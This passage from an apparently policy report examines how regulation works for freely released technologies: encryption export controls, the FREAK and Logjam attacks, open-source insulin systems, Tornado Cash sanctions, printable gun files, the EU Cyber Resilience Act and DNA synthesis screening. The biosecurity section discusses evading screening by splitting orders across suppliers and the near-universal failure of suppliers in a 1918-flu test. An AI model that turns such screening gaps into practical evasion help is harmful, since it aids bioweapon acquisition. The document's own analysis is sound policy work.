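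Their interest in the result does not make the count wrong, and 805 products would be hard to invent. But the researchers relied largely on manufacturers' descriptions of their own products. When the National Research Council's committee looked at the earlier database, the company had brochures for every product but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found that one British program accepted one-character keys. The manual for another product recommended using an invented word of six to eight letters as a key, such as "billbum" for a user called Bill. An eavesdropper could guess such a key far faster than the advertised encryption would suggest. The committee did not think American products were any better on average.

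The Commerce Department and the NSA finished the government's own study in 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. NSA analysts tested 28 foreign products and found some less secure than their makers claimed, according to a Commerce Department press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. The sample was small, and the NSA also had an interest in the outcome because it benefited from the controls. The department also sent a questionnaire to about 200 American firms, but only 36 replied. William Reinsch, the official responsible for export controls, called this disappointing in his Senate testimony (Reinsch 1996, in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

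The government study found that foreign companies competed well in specialised security programs, but that almost all general-purpose software with built-in encryption, such as word processors and databases, was American, both in the United States and abroad. Most of this software used keys of 40 bits or fewer so that it could be exported freely. A foreign bank that wanted strong encryption could find a German or British supplier, but an office worker who bought a word processor got whatever encryption its American maker had included.

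The two studies therefore conflict less than they might appear to. Hoffman and colleagues showed that a determined buyer had plenty of products to choose from by 1999, but they did not count users, so their figures cannot show how many people used those products.

### Why everyday products stayed weak

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they argue that the controls substantially reduced the everyday use of encryption, both abroad and in the United States, where no law restricted its use. They think that by the 1990s the government valued the domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

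Their explanation is that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it could not afford a product it couldn't export. An export ban had cost American firms little in 1950, because they had few foreign customers, but by the 1990s it could determine whether a product succeeded.

The company might still have added strong encryption for its American customers, but people don't buy a word processor or a database for its security. Engineers also have to design security in from the beginning, so if they leave it out of the exportable product, they can't easily add it later.

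The remaining option was to make two versions, a stronger one for the United States and a weaker one for export. The company would have to market and maintain both, and the two usually had to work with each other. Foreign customers could also see that they were getting the inferior version. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had wanted security badly enough, but American demand was too weak.

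The National Research Council's report supports much of this account. Netscape produced two versions of its popular early web browser. The version it sold in American shops could use 128-bit keys, but the version it offered for download was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was so much easier that far more Americans ended up with the weak version. Microsoft shipped one edition of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that American users could replace with a stronger one, and the council's committee expected many not to bother.

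Another company dropped all encryption from one of its products because the export process looked too difficult. It even dropped the features that check a user's identity, which it could have exported without trouble. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which wanted to be able to read criminals' messages, told the committee in 1995 that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products within the United States.

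It is harder to say how much of the weakness came from the controls. The committee concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, but noted that most Americans did not use encryption either, though they could legally buy any kind. Many people did not think about security. Diffie and Landau themselves say that encryption was also difficult to build into communication systems and brought little benefit until most other people had it. Nobody measured what companies would have shipped without the controls. The best evidence that the controls had an effect is the Netscape case, because the company had already built the strong version but did not offer it to everyone for download because of the export rule.

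Weak products also exposed American firms. The committee heard that intruders broke into a multinational company's customer support offices in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

### FREAK and Logjam

The controls also left weak encryption in web servers for 15 years after January 2000. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on an encryption method. During the 1990s, engineers added "export-grade" methods to the choices, with public keys of no more than 512 bits, so that exported browsers could connect to American sites. Hardly anyone needed these methods after the rule ended, but many servers and browsers still supported them.

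In 2015 researchers disclosed two ways to exploit this. In one, called FREAK, an attacker on the network between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website sends a 512-bit key. A browser should reject a weak key that it never asked for, but several widely used ones accepted it. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or alter the traffic between them. The other attack, Logjam, does much the same to a different method of agreeing keys, named after Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman. It exploits a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked even against browsers that had implemented the protocol correctly.

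The researchers scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade keys. About 37 percent of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK, and about 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to Logjam. These figures don't count actual attacks, for which an attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a faulty browser. The people who maintained the software deserve some of the blame, since they could have removed the old methods at any time after 2000. But those methods existed only because the export rules had created a demand for deliberately weak keys.

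### Scoring the controls

The answers to the five questions depend on what the controls were for. According to the National Research Council's committee, the ultimate goal of the controls was to keep strong encryption away from the people and governments whose messages the United States wanted to read. The controls also delayed the general spread of encryption and gave officials influence over what American companies built. The table scores the controls as they stood in the mid-1990s, first for their effect on users determined to get strong encryption and then for their effect on the encryption built into ordinary products.

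| Question | Determined users | Ordinary products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Fails for free software. Nobody had settled when an upload became an export. | Holds. The company answered for each product it shipped. |
| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Fails. They could use PGP, foreign products or code printed in a book. | Mostly holds. Few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. |
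| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Fails. Customs opened its PGP case two years after the release. | Holds. Companies had to show officials their products before exporting them. |
| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Fails. Nobody could recall the copies of PGP. | Fails, but this mattered less while companies waited for approval. |
| 5. Who is still covered, and do they cause the harm? | Fails. Major powers made their own encryption. | Partly. Ordinary users were still covered, and their unencrypted traffic made mass interception easier. |

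By the 1990s, the policy had little hope of denying strong encryption to capable foreign governments. The committee noted that some important targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice, and that American export rules could not affect it. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a product without encryption, along with its source code, to a friendly foreign firm, which could add encryption and resell the product from a country with weaker controls.

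The policy worked for much longer as a way to delay the general use of encryption. Diffie and Landau count forty successful years out of fifty. The intelligence officials who spoke to the committee expected to lose much of their access eventually and wanted to postpone that, so they got a good part of what they wanted. Anyone drafting export controls on AI models would have to decide which of these aims to pursue.

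The controls mostly affected people who were not trying to evade them, and most of those people had done nothing to justify a restriction. Kraakman's concern about burdening innocent people applies especially strongly here, because the controls took away a protection. Americans who downloaded the 40-bit Netscape browser had encrypted traffic that was easier to read, both for the NSA and for a student with a fast computer.

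## Open-source software and published files: rules without a seller to apply to

American export officials could delay a company's product, but they could do little about the encryption program PGP, because its author gave it away and there was no shipment to stop. Programmers have since published free software that doses insulin or hides payments, and free design files for printing pistols. In each case, officials applied a rule written for someone who sells, ships or owns a product, and when nobody fitted that description, they had to look for another control point. More recently, the European Union has tried to decide in advance how to treat software that nobody sells, in a law on software security.

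### Insulin systems that patients build themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves for life. Too much insulin can knock a person unconscious within hours. Many patients wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that tracks their blood sugar. An automated insulin delivery system adds a program that uses the sensor's readings to adjust the pump's dose every five minutes.

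In the United States, a company needs FDA authorisation to sell an automated insulin delivery system, but a patient who connects her own pump and sensor isn't selling anything. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote a program that linked older models of pump and sensor. In 2015 they published the code so that anyone could build a system, according to The Hospitalist (2022). The project became OpenAPS, and Loop, another free program, does much the same job on an iPhone. Patients had open-source systems for years before companies sold their own, according to Medical Xpress' *'Open source' automated insulin delivery systems help people with type 1 diabetes* (2022).

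These patients avoided only part of the FDA's control. They still bought factory-made pumps and sensors, and the early builders needed certain older pumps that could be controlled by radio. Medtronic, which made those pumps, recalled them in June 2019 because a stranger nearby could have controlled them too. A month earlier, the FDA had warned patients against unapproved devices and algorithms after a report that one such system had given a patient too much insulin. The agency could do little more than warn patients, because it had no application to reject and the whole system had no manufacturer to regulate.

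Some doctors shared the agency's worry, and the CREATE trial was designed to address it. It was the first randomised trial of an open-source system, The Hospitalist reports. Researchers at four sites in New Zealand recruited 97 people, 48 of them children. They randomly assigned 44 to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor that did not communicate with each other, according to Medical Xpress' *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range* (2022). The open-source group used a commercial pump and sensor with a modified version of an existing Android app, which ran the algorithm from OpenAPS (2022).

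The researchers measured time in range, the share of the day a person's blood sugar is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that after 24 weeks it had risen from 61.2 to 71.2 percent in the open-source group and fallen from 57.7 to 54.5 percent in the other. Drug Topics' *Open source automated insulin delivery systems may lead to glycemic control improvement* gives the difference between the groups as 14 percentage points, or about three hours and twenty minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The trial report, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), states that two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

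The trial is good evidence that the algorithm works, but weaker evidence that building a system at home is safe. The researchers chose the hardware and software, which removed many of the mistakes people could make when assembling their own, and a trial of 97 people could easily miss a rare fault. The control group had no automation, so the results can't be used to compare the open-source system with a commercial one.

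*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 more typical users, who had set up Loop alone or with help from its online community. The average time their glucose was in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent over six months. But the study had no control group, and the participants were managing their diabetes fairly well before they started. Some of the researchers worked for Tidepool, a non-profit organisation that wanted to take Loop through FDA review.

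Tidepool submitted data from that study, and in January 2023 the FDA cleared its version of the program, Tidepool Loop, for people aged six and over. For that version, the agency again had a named party responsible for faults and updates. The evidence came partly from patients who had skipped the approval process, and anyone who preferred the free version could still build it.

Bypassing the approval rule did little harm to outsiders because the person who took the risk was usually the patient, or a parent with strong reason to be careful. An approval rule still protects patients who cannot judge the code themselves, but in this case it also made them wait for a treatment that patients with more technical skill already had.

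### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Ethereum is a public ledger on which people pay each other in a currency called ether. Accounts carry no names, but anyone can read every payment, so an observer who links one account to a person can follow that person's other payments. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides the link between the account that sends ether and the account that receives it. A user pays 100 ether into a common pool, gets a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new account. An observer could match the two payments if she were the only user, but when there are thousands, the observer can't tell whose 100 ether came out.

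The pools are "smart contracts", programs that run on the ledger. Their developers could change them at first. Judge Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the developers gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and that nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools since.

When the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a foreign person or organisation on its sanctions list, Americans may no longer deal with its property. This usually works because a bank freezes an account. On 8 August 2022, OFAC listed the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts. The government accused the service of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus (Lang, 2025, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

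The code kept running because no bank stood between the pools and their users. Anyone with an internet connection could still deposit money, and the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing theirs.

Most customers left anyway. Daily deposits fell by about 83 percent after the announcement, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). On the day of the announcement, 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether in what the researchers call a panic exit. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other operator, stopped handling them. Yet between 9 August and 1 October, 487 accounts deposited about 47,057 ether, then worth some $63 million. The average was nearly 97 ether per account, a large sum for a casual user.

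Use stayed low throughout 2023 and 2024 and did not recover when the government lifted the sanctions, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). The paper tracked deposits, withdrawals, balances and first-time users on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025, so its data cover only about three months after the sanctions ended. The researchers attribute much of the decline to users' fear of legal trouble and of damage to their reputations.

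It is harder to say how much of this the listing itself caused. Within days of the listing, Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, which would have frightened people too. Some customers may also have moved to other services, though the 2022 researchers found only a tiny increase in use in August at one rival mixer, which had been almost idle in July.

The intended targets may have remained largely free to carry on despite a large fall in total use. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported in March 2024 that Lazarus had gone back to Tornado Cash. A few months earlier, police had seized Sinbad, another mixer the group had used, which was possible because Sinbad had operators and servers.

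Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. Judge Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, he concluded that they are not property and that OFAC had no power to block them. The Treasury argued that its regulations also covered contracts and services "of any nature", but the court replied that the pools were neither, and that even a contract or service had to be something a person could own to count as property.

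The ruling left room for Congress to regulate self-running code. Willett wrote that Congress could update a statute that dates from the 1970s. The users had also challenged the sanctions under the First Amendment, which earlier plaintiffs had used to defend encryption code, but they lost that argument in the trial court and did not appeal it.

The ruling covered only code that nobody controls. Many similar projects keep some control over their software, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's note, suggests that OFAC could still sanction those. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that a developer who keeps the power to fix a fault or shut out a thief may expose the project to sanctions. Giving up that power is safer, so developers have an incentive to do it, though lawmakers who want someone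 to remain answerable would prefer that they keep it.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. Lang reports that the department cited legal and policy questions about using sanctions as technology changes. By then prosecutors had turned to the developers, who could be imprisoned. A Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024. American prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov.

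Storm was tried in New York in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors focused on the business around the pools, including the website and how the founders profited, rather than on the publication of code alone. In August the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry the two undecided charges.

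Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers never control users' money. Prosecution can still deter a developer who runs a business around the code, but it does not affect the pools.

### Printable gun files, parts kits and printers

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the design files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Federal law generally let people make guns for their own use, so the State Department turned to the export rules that had once covered PGP. It wrote to Wilson that posting the files might have exported weapons data without a licence, and told the group to take them down while officials decided.

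Wilson complied with the letter, which applied only to the one publisher that had identified itself. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days, and others had put copies on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and failed to win an early order allowing it to publish. In 2018 the government reversed its position and agreed to a settlement that would have let the files go back up on 1 August. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication the day before. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The new rules require a licence to post a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to make a gun, or its frame or receiver (the part that federal law treats as the gun). They took full effect in 2021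 after further litigation.

All this concerned who was allowed to post the files openly from the United States. Anyone who already had a copy could use it during that time, and Lieb (2026) notes in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that designs for printable guns are still available online.

Gun parts kits were easier to regulate than published files because they had sellers. A kit contained most of a gun, with an unfinished frame or receiver. Sellers did not count the kits as firearms, so buyers got them without serial numbers or background checks. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated kits as firearms if people could readily turn them into guns. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority described a kit that someone who had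 never seen it before turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools.

The court rejected the challengers' argument that the law could never cover such kits, but it held only that the law covered some of them. The rule again gives officials a seller to regulate when a gun is made from one of those kits. It does not help when someone prints a frame at home, because there is no sale at which to check the buyer.

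The available figures can't show how much the rule reduced crime. Police forces recovered and reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb, citing a Justice Department report. The rule took effect in August 2022, so the figures cover little more than its first year, and many of the guns recovered in that time would have been made before the rule. The report does not give the number that came from printers. Some of the rise may be due to police forces learning to recognise and report such guns.

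About a third of American states ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers. In 2026 New York passed the first law that could require 3D printers sold for homes and businesses to block the printing of gun parts. California passed its own printer law in September. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the California law exempts existing machines and that its main duty cannot begin until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts.

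The idea resembles the banknote detector in photocopiers, but gun parts are harder to detect. A gun part carries no hidden mark, its designer can change its shape or divide it into pieces, and the software may struggle to distinguish it from a bracket or a length of tube. Udinmwen warns that printers may refuse ordinary machine parts. The world also has more than three million 3D printers, by a trade association's estimate that Lieb cites, up from about 30,000 in 2012.

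Printer controls could still deter casual users, as happened with banknotes. A teenager who downloads a well-known design might well give up when the printer blocks it, if the software can recognise such designs reliably. But the controls won't stop someone who is prepared to edit the file, replace the printer's software or buy an old machine. Nobody has yet measured how many people who print guns belong to each group, and the printer laws are too new for there to be evidence of their effect.

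### Free software under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its duties apply when a firm places a product on the market, which made it unclear how to treat software that is given away. Most commercial software contains components that volunteers wrote and released for free. Treating those releases as products might give a student who posted code online the duties of a manufacturer, but exempting them might leave nobody responsible for much of the code inside commercial products.

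The first draft, in 2022, worried open-source organisations because it left the boundary between the two unclear. The final Act excludes free and open-source software that its maker does not supply in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the software is commercial, and so is charging for technical support beyond what it costs to provide. Accepting donations without the intention of making a profit is not. People who merely contribute code to someone else's project do not become responsible for it. (The EU's AI Act has open-source exemptions of its own, with different conditions.)

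Suppose a volunteer in Tartu writes a small date-reading program and publishes it for free, and a company in Milan puts it into a thermostat. The volunteer has no obligations under the Act. They fall on the company, as the first business to sell the program. The company must take care in choosing the component and is responsible for the security of the whole thermostat when it goes on sale. If it finds a flaw in the volunteer's code, it must report the flaw to whoever maintains that code and share any fix it has written.

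Besides volunteers and companies, foundations often look after a project for years without selling it. The Act calls such a body an "open-source software steward", which it defines as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. An individual can't be a steward. A steward must adopt and document a security policy, including how the project handles vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must also report attacks on the software to the extent that it helps develop that software.

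These duties are deliberately light. The authorities can order a steward to correct a failing but cannot fine it, whereas a manufacturer that breaks the main requirements faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The drafters had reason to be cautious, because a foundation that gives software away can stop doing so, leaving the companies that depend on it worse off.

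The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The security requirements for products apply from 11 December 2027. As the Act is written, the article that sets out the steward's duties, including its duty to report, applies from the same date.

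People can still bypass the Act by downloading the Tartu program directly, in which case no manufacturer has checked it for them. That gap is tolerable if most people get free software inside products they buy, as thermostat owners do. The gap is wider for programmers and system administrators, who routinely install free software themselves. A steward, if the project has one, fills part of the gap.

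It is too early to know whether the Act makes free software safer. Researchers could compare how quickly projects fix reported flaws before and after the steward's duties take effect in December 2027, and how quickly projects with stewards fix them compared with similar projects without stewards. They would need to collect the "before" figures now.

### Comparing the four on the five questions

The table scores the first rule officials applied in each of the first three cases, and the Cyber Resilience Act as it applies to free software.

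| Question | Home-built insulin systems | Tornado Cash | Printable gun files | Free software under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Fails. No company sold the complete system. | Fails. Nobody controlled the pools. | Partly. The first publisher answered, but not those who copied the files. | Mostly holds. The firm that sells a product answers for its free components. |
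| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Partly. Patients needed some skill and a compatible pump. | Fails. Anyone could pay into the pools directly. | Fails. Copies were free and easy to find. | Partly. Anyone can download the software, but many people get it inside a product. |
| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Fails. The FDA had no application to review. | Fails. Payments were public, but OFAC acted two years after the developers gave up control. | Fails. The letter came after the downloads. | Unknown. The main duties have not begun. |
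| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Partly. Medtronic could recall old pumps, but nobody could recall the code. | Fails. Nobody can remove the pools. | Fails. Nobody can recall the copies. | Partly. A manufacturer can send out a fix, but old copies remain. |
| 5. Who is still covered, and do they cause the harm? | Partly. Approval still covered less technical patients, and most of the risk fell on the builders. | Partly. Cautious users left, but North Korean hackers could stay. | Unknown. Federal figures do not separate printed guns. | Unknown. Nobody has measured how much harm comes from direct downloads. |

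The evidence for the controls that replaced the original rules is uneven. Patients who use insulin systems benefit from having a reviewed version of a program that performed well in studies. But those studies tested the program rather than the review, and they do not show how many people switched from the free version to the cleared one or whether switching made them safer. The kit rule could plausibly work because it restores a sale at which someone can check the buyer, but the federal count ends too early to test this.

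The strongest evidence of changed behaviour is for pressure on users, because deposits to Tornado Cash fell, though the fall is little evidence of what the hackers did. A mixer hides each customer among the rest, so it becomes less useful to criminals as honest users leave. The same effect is unlikely with other published files, such as gun files, which work just as well if only one person still has them.

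## DIY biology and unapproved seeds: rules tied to funding, sale and approval

A computer can run a published program straight away, but a person who wants to alter a living thing also needs cells, chemicals and some laboratory practice. Hobbyists have managed to get all three. DIY biology, or community biology, is laboratory work done outside universities and companies, often in garages or shared workshops. Eireiner (2025), who interviewed 23 practitioners in Britain, Germany and Canada for *Make your own laboratory*, says it began in American cities in the early 2000s. Much of the work is modest, such as using a kit to make harmless bacteria glow or smell of bananas. It is also cheap, and one Canadian founder told a government-hosted meeting that setting up his lab had cost $3,000.

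### Which American rules reach a home lab

The United States has no general law on laboratory safety. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (2026) describes a patchwork of federal statutes, agency regulations, funding conditions and voluntary guidance.

The main rules on genetic engineering are guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. They grew out of the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists called for strict self-restraint until they better understood the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The NIH made those principles binding on the research it funded, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (2018) recounts. Other federal agencies adopted them, but they influenced private work only indirectly. A university that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow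 the guidelines in all of it, including privately sponsored projects. Someone who alters yeast in a garage at their own expense does not have to follow them.

Drug law probably won't apply to her either, because it covers products and their distribution. She would need the FDA's approval to sell the yeast as a treatment for arthritis, but not to run an experiment that never leaves the garage.

Some laws apply to possession itself, regardless of who funds the work or whether anything is sold. Anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and it is a crime to hold a biological agent without a peaceful justification. These laws cover the most dangerous material but almost nothing that hobbyists do.

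### Gene-editing kits

The ODIN, a California company founded by Josiah Zayner, sold kits for editing bacterial genes with CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. In October 2017, in front of an audience, Zayner injected his arm with DNA intended to make the muscle grow, but there is no good evidence that it worked.

The next month the FDA stated that companies were offering the public gene therapies to use on themselves, and kits for making them, and that selling these products was against the law. It did not announce any penalty for people who inject themselves with something they have made. It also did not settle what happens when a company sells a kit for use on bacteria and the buyer intends to use it on a person. American drug law depends largely on what the seller intends a product to do, so the same enzyme can be classed as a drug or as laboratory equipment.

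California passed a law on the kits in 2019, and it took effect in 2020. Anyone who sells a gene therapy kit in the state must display a notice that the kit is not for self-administration, both on the package and on the website where customers will see it before they buy. The notice may help buyers who have misunderstood what the kit is for, but it will hardly stop someone who has watched Zayner and wants to copy him. It may also help sellers, who can cite it as evidence that the product was never meant for people. Nobody counts self-injections, so whether the law reduced them is unknown.

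### Countries that regulate the work itself

In Britain, people must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before they first use any premises for genetic modification. Riskier work needs a further notification or the regulator's consent. The duty applies to a garage as much as to a university, regardless of who funds the work or whether anybody sells the result.

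Germany is stricter. In 2017 its federal consumer protection office warned buyers of gene-editing kits that they could be fined up to €50,000 for using them outside an approved facility. Bavarian officials also tested kits from The ODIN, which were supposed to contain a harmless laboratory strain, and found bacteria that could cause disease, some of them resistant to antibiotics. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low.

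A rule on the activity itself legally covers work that the American rules miss, but it depends on people reporting their own work, because officials cannot see what they do at home. Most of the British practitioners who spoke to Eireiner said no regulator had ever contacted them.

Britain has fewer active community labs than it had a decade ago, though the notification rule is not necessarily the cause. One organiser remembered 2016 and 2017 as the height of the "craze". A lab in Manchester later closed, and one in Nottingham seems to have stopped work. By 2022 only two community labs in the country, in London and Cambridge, had notified the HSE of genetic modification work.

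The timing is weak evidence that the rule caused the decline. Britain already required notification when the first of these labs opened in 2011, so the rule was in force while the movement grew and while it shrank. The organisers blamed high rents, lack of money, exhausted volunteers and the pandemic. One of them said no policy had been a barrier and praised the HSE's guidance as more detailed than anything in America. Labs also closed in Canada, where regulators are friendlier to the movement. Montreal's gave up its premises in 2022.

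The interviews don't settle whether the rule deterred people either. Eireiner spoke to only seven people in Britain and found them through events and referrals. Someone who read the guidance in 2015 and decided not to bother would not have been at those events. The study also has no count of notified labs at the peak to compare with the two in 2022. Testing the effect of notification would require the HSE's records for each year and a way to find people who gave up before they started.

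### How much risk hobbyists pose

In 2010, a US presidential commission on bioethics expressed concern that private researchers were working without the institutional procedures that make scientists accountable. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) collects several later proposals. Landrain and colleagues wanted the DIY biology movement to find a binding way to handle safety, and Caplan and colleagues suggested an international clearing house where sellers of genetic sequences would have to register and check their customers' credentials and training.

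Other researchers think the critics underestimate existing oversight. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risks at Cambridge, argued in 2021 that discussions of regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how far the labs regulate themselves. For example, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) reports that BioCurious, a community lab in Silicon Valley, requires safety training for everyone who uses its wet lab, whatever their qualifications, and that a committee reviews any request to work with an organism not on an approved list. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* concludes that the present framework, which relies on self-regulation, is adequate for now.

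They also point out that hobbyists can't do very much. Biologists learn much of their craft by working next to someone experienced, and amateurs struggle even with simple experiments. A Canadian practitioner admitted to Eireiner that there was "not too much to show for it". *Safe-by-Design* (2017) likewise found no recorded breakthroughs from community labs, and noted that these labs typically need the same permissions as other labs for some work.

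This is persuasive about the typical member of a community lab, but less so about a skilled person working alone. In a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites, 76 percent of DIY biologists had a natural science degree or were studying for one, so the movement does not consist only of beginners. A lab's safety committee can supervise only the people who join. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would have good reason to avoid a lab where other biologists might notice, and so would not appear in a study of community labs. The two sides are partly discussing different people. Self-regulation looks adequate for hobbyists on the evidence so far, but a control on someone working alone has to apply to something he needs from others.

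### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The best candidate for a chokepoint is DNA itself. Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually enter its sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. Before making the DNA, a supplier that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, an employee considers what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The supplier also checks who the customer is. It may approve a vaccine institute's order after a phone call, but refuse a stranger with a rented mailbox and report them to the FBI.

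Software cannot usefully check very short pieces of DNA on their own. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-letter sequences. Each would appear by chance roughly 3,000 times in the three billion letters of the human genome, so a match of that length is uninformative. There are about 10³⁰ possible 50-letter sequences, which makes a chance match practically impossible, although DNA that a harmless organism shares with a dangerous relative can still cause a false alarm. New US rules require suppliers to screen orders of 50 letters or more.

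Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that an attacker could buy many shorter pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them, according to Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The objection is now stronger because recent advances in assembling short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself, according to Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening, which makes their admission somewhat more credible.

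Suppliers outside the voluntary screening system are another gap. Many large companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, but other companies have not had to join. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test published in 2024, Esvelt's group sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments.

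Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen orders, and that 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four in five suppliers screen, and those suppliers catch nine in ten dangerous orders, a single dangerous order has a 72 percent chance of being stopped. If someone sends that order to five suppliers picked at random, and their checks are independent, the chance that all five stop it is 0.72⁵, or about 19 percent, but the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.28⁵, or 99.8 percent. Refusals alone would therefore do little to stop a persistent buyer, but a prompt report to the police could protect well, provided that somebody acts on it. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax, since a buyer who knew could choose those suppliers instead of picking at random.

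Benchtop synthesisers are harder to control because they make DNA in the user's own lab, which leaves the supplier no orders to check after the sale. The machine itself has to block certain jobs, as photocopiers do when they detect the hidden mark on a banknote. Dangerous DNA carries no such mark, so the machine has to compare each sequence with a list. That list grows as scientists learn more, so the machine needs regular updates or a connection to an outside screener. Monrad and colleagues report that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

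An attacker might also do without synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

### United States policy in late 2026

American nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government revised that guidance in 2023 and then turned it into a funding requirement. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the resulting framework of April 2024 required researchers with federal life sciences money to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and for a year and a half it was unclear what would follow.

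The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run each order of 50 letters or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

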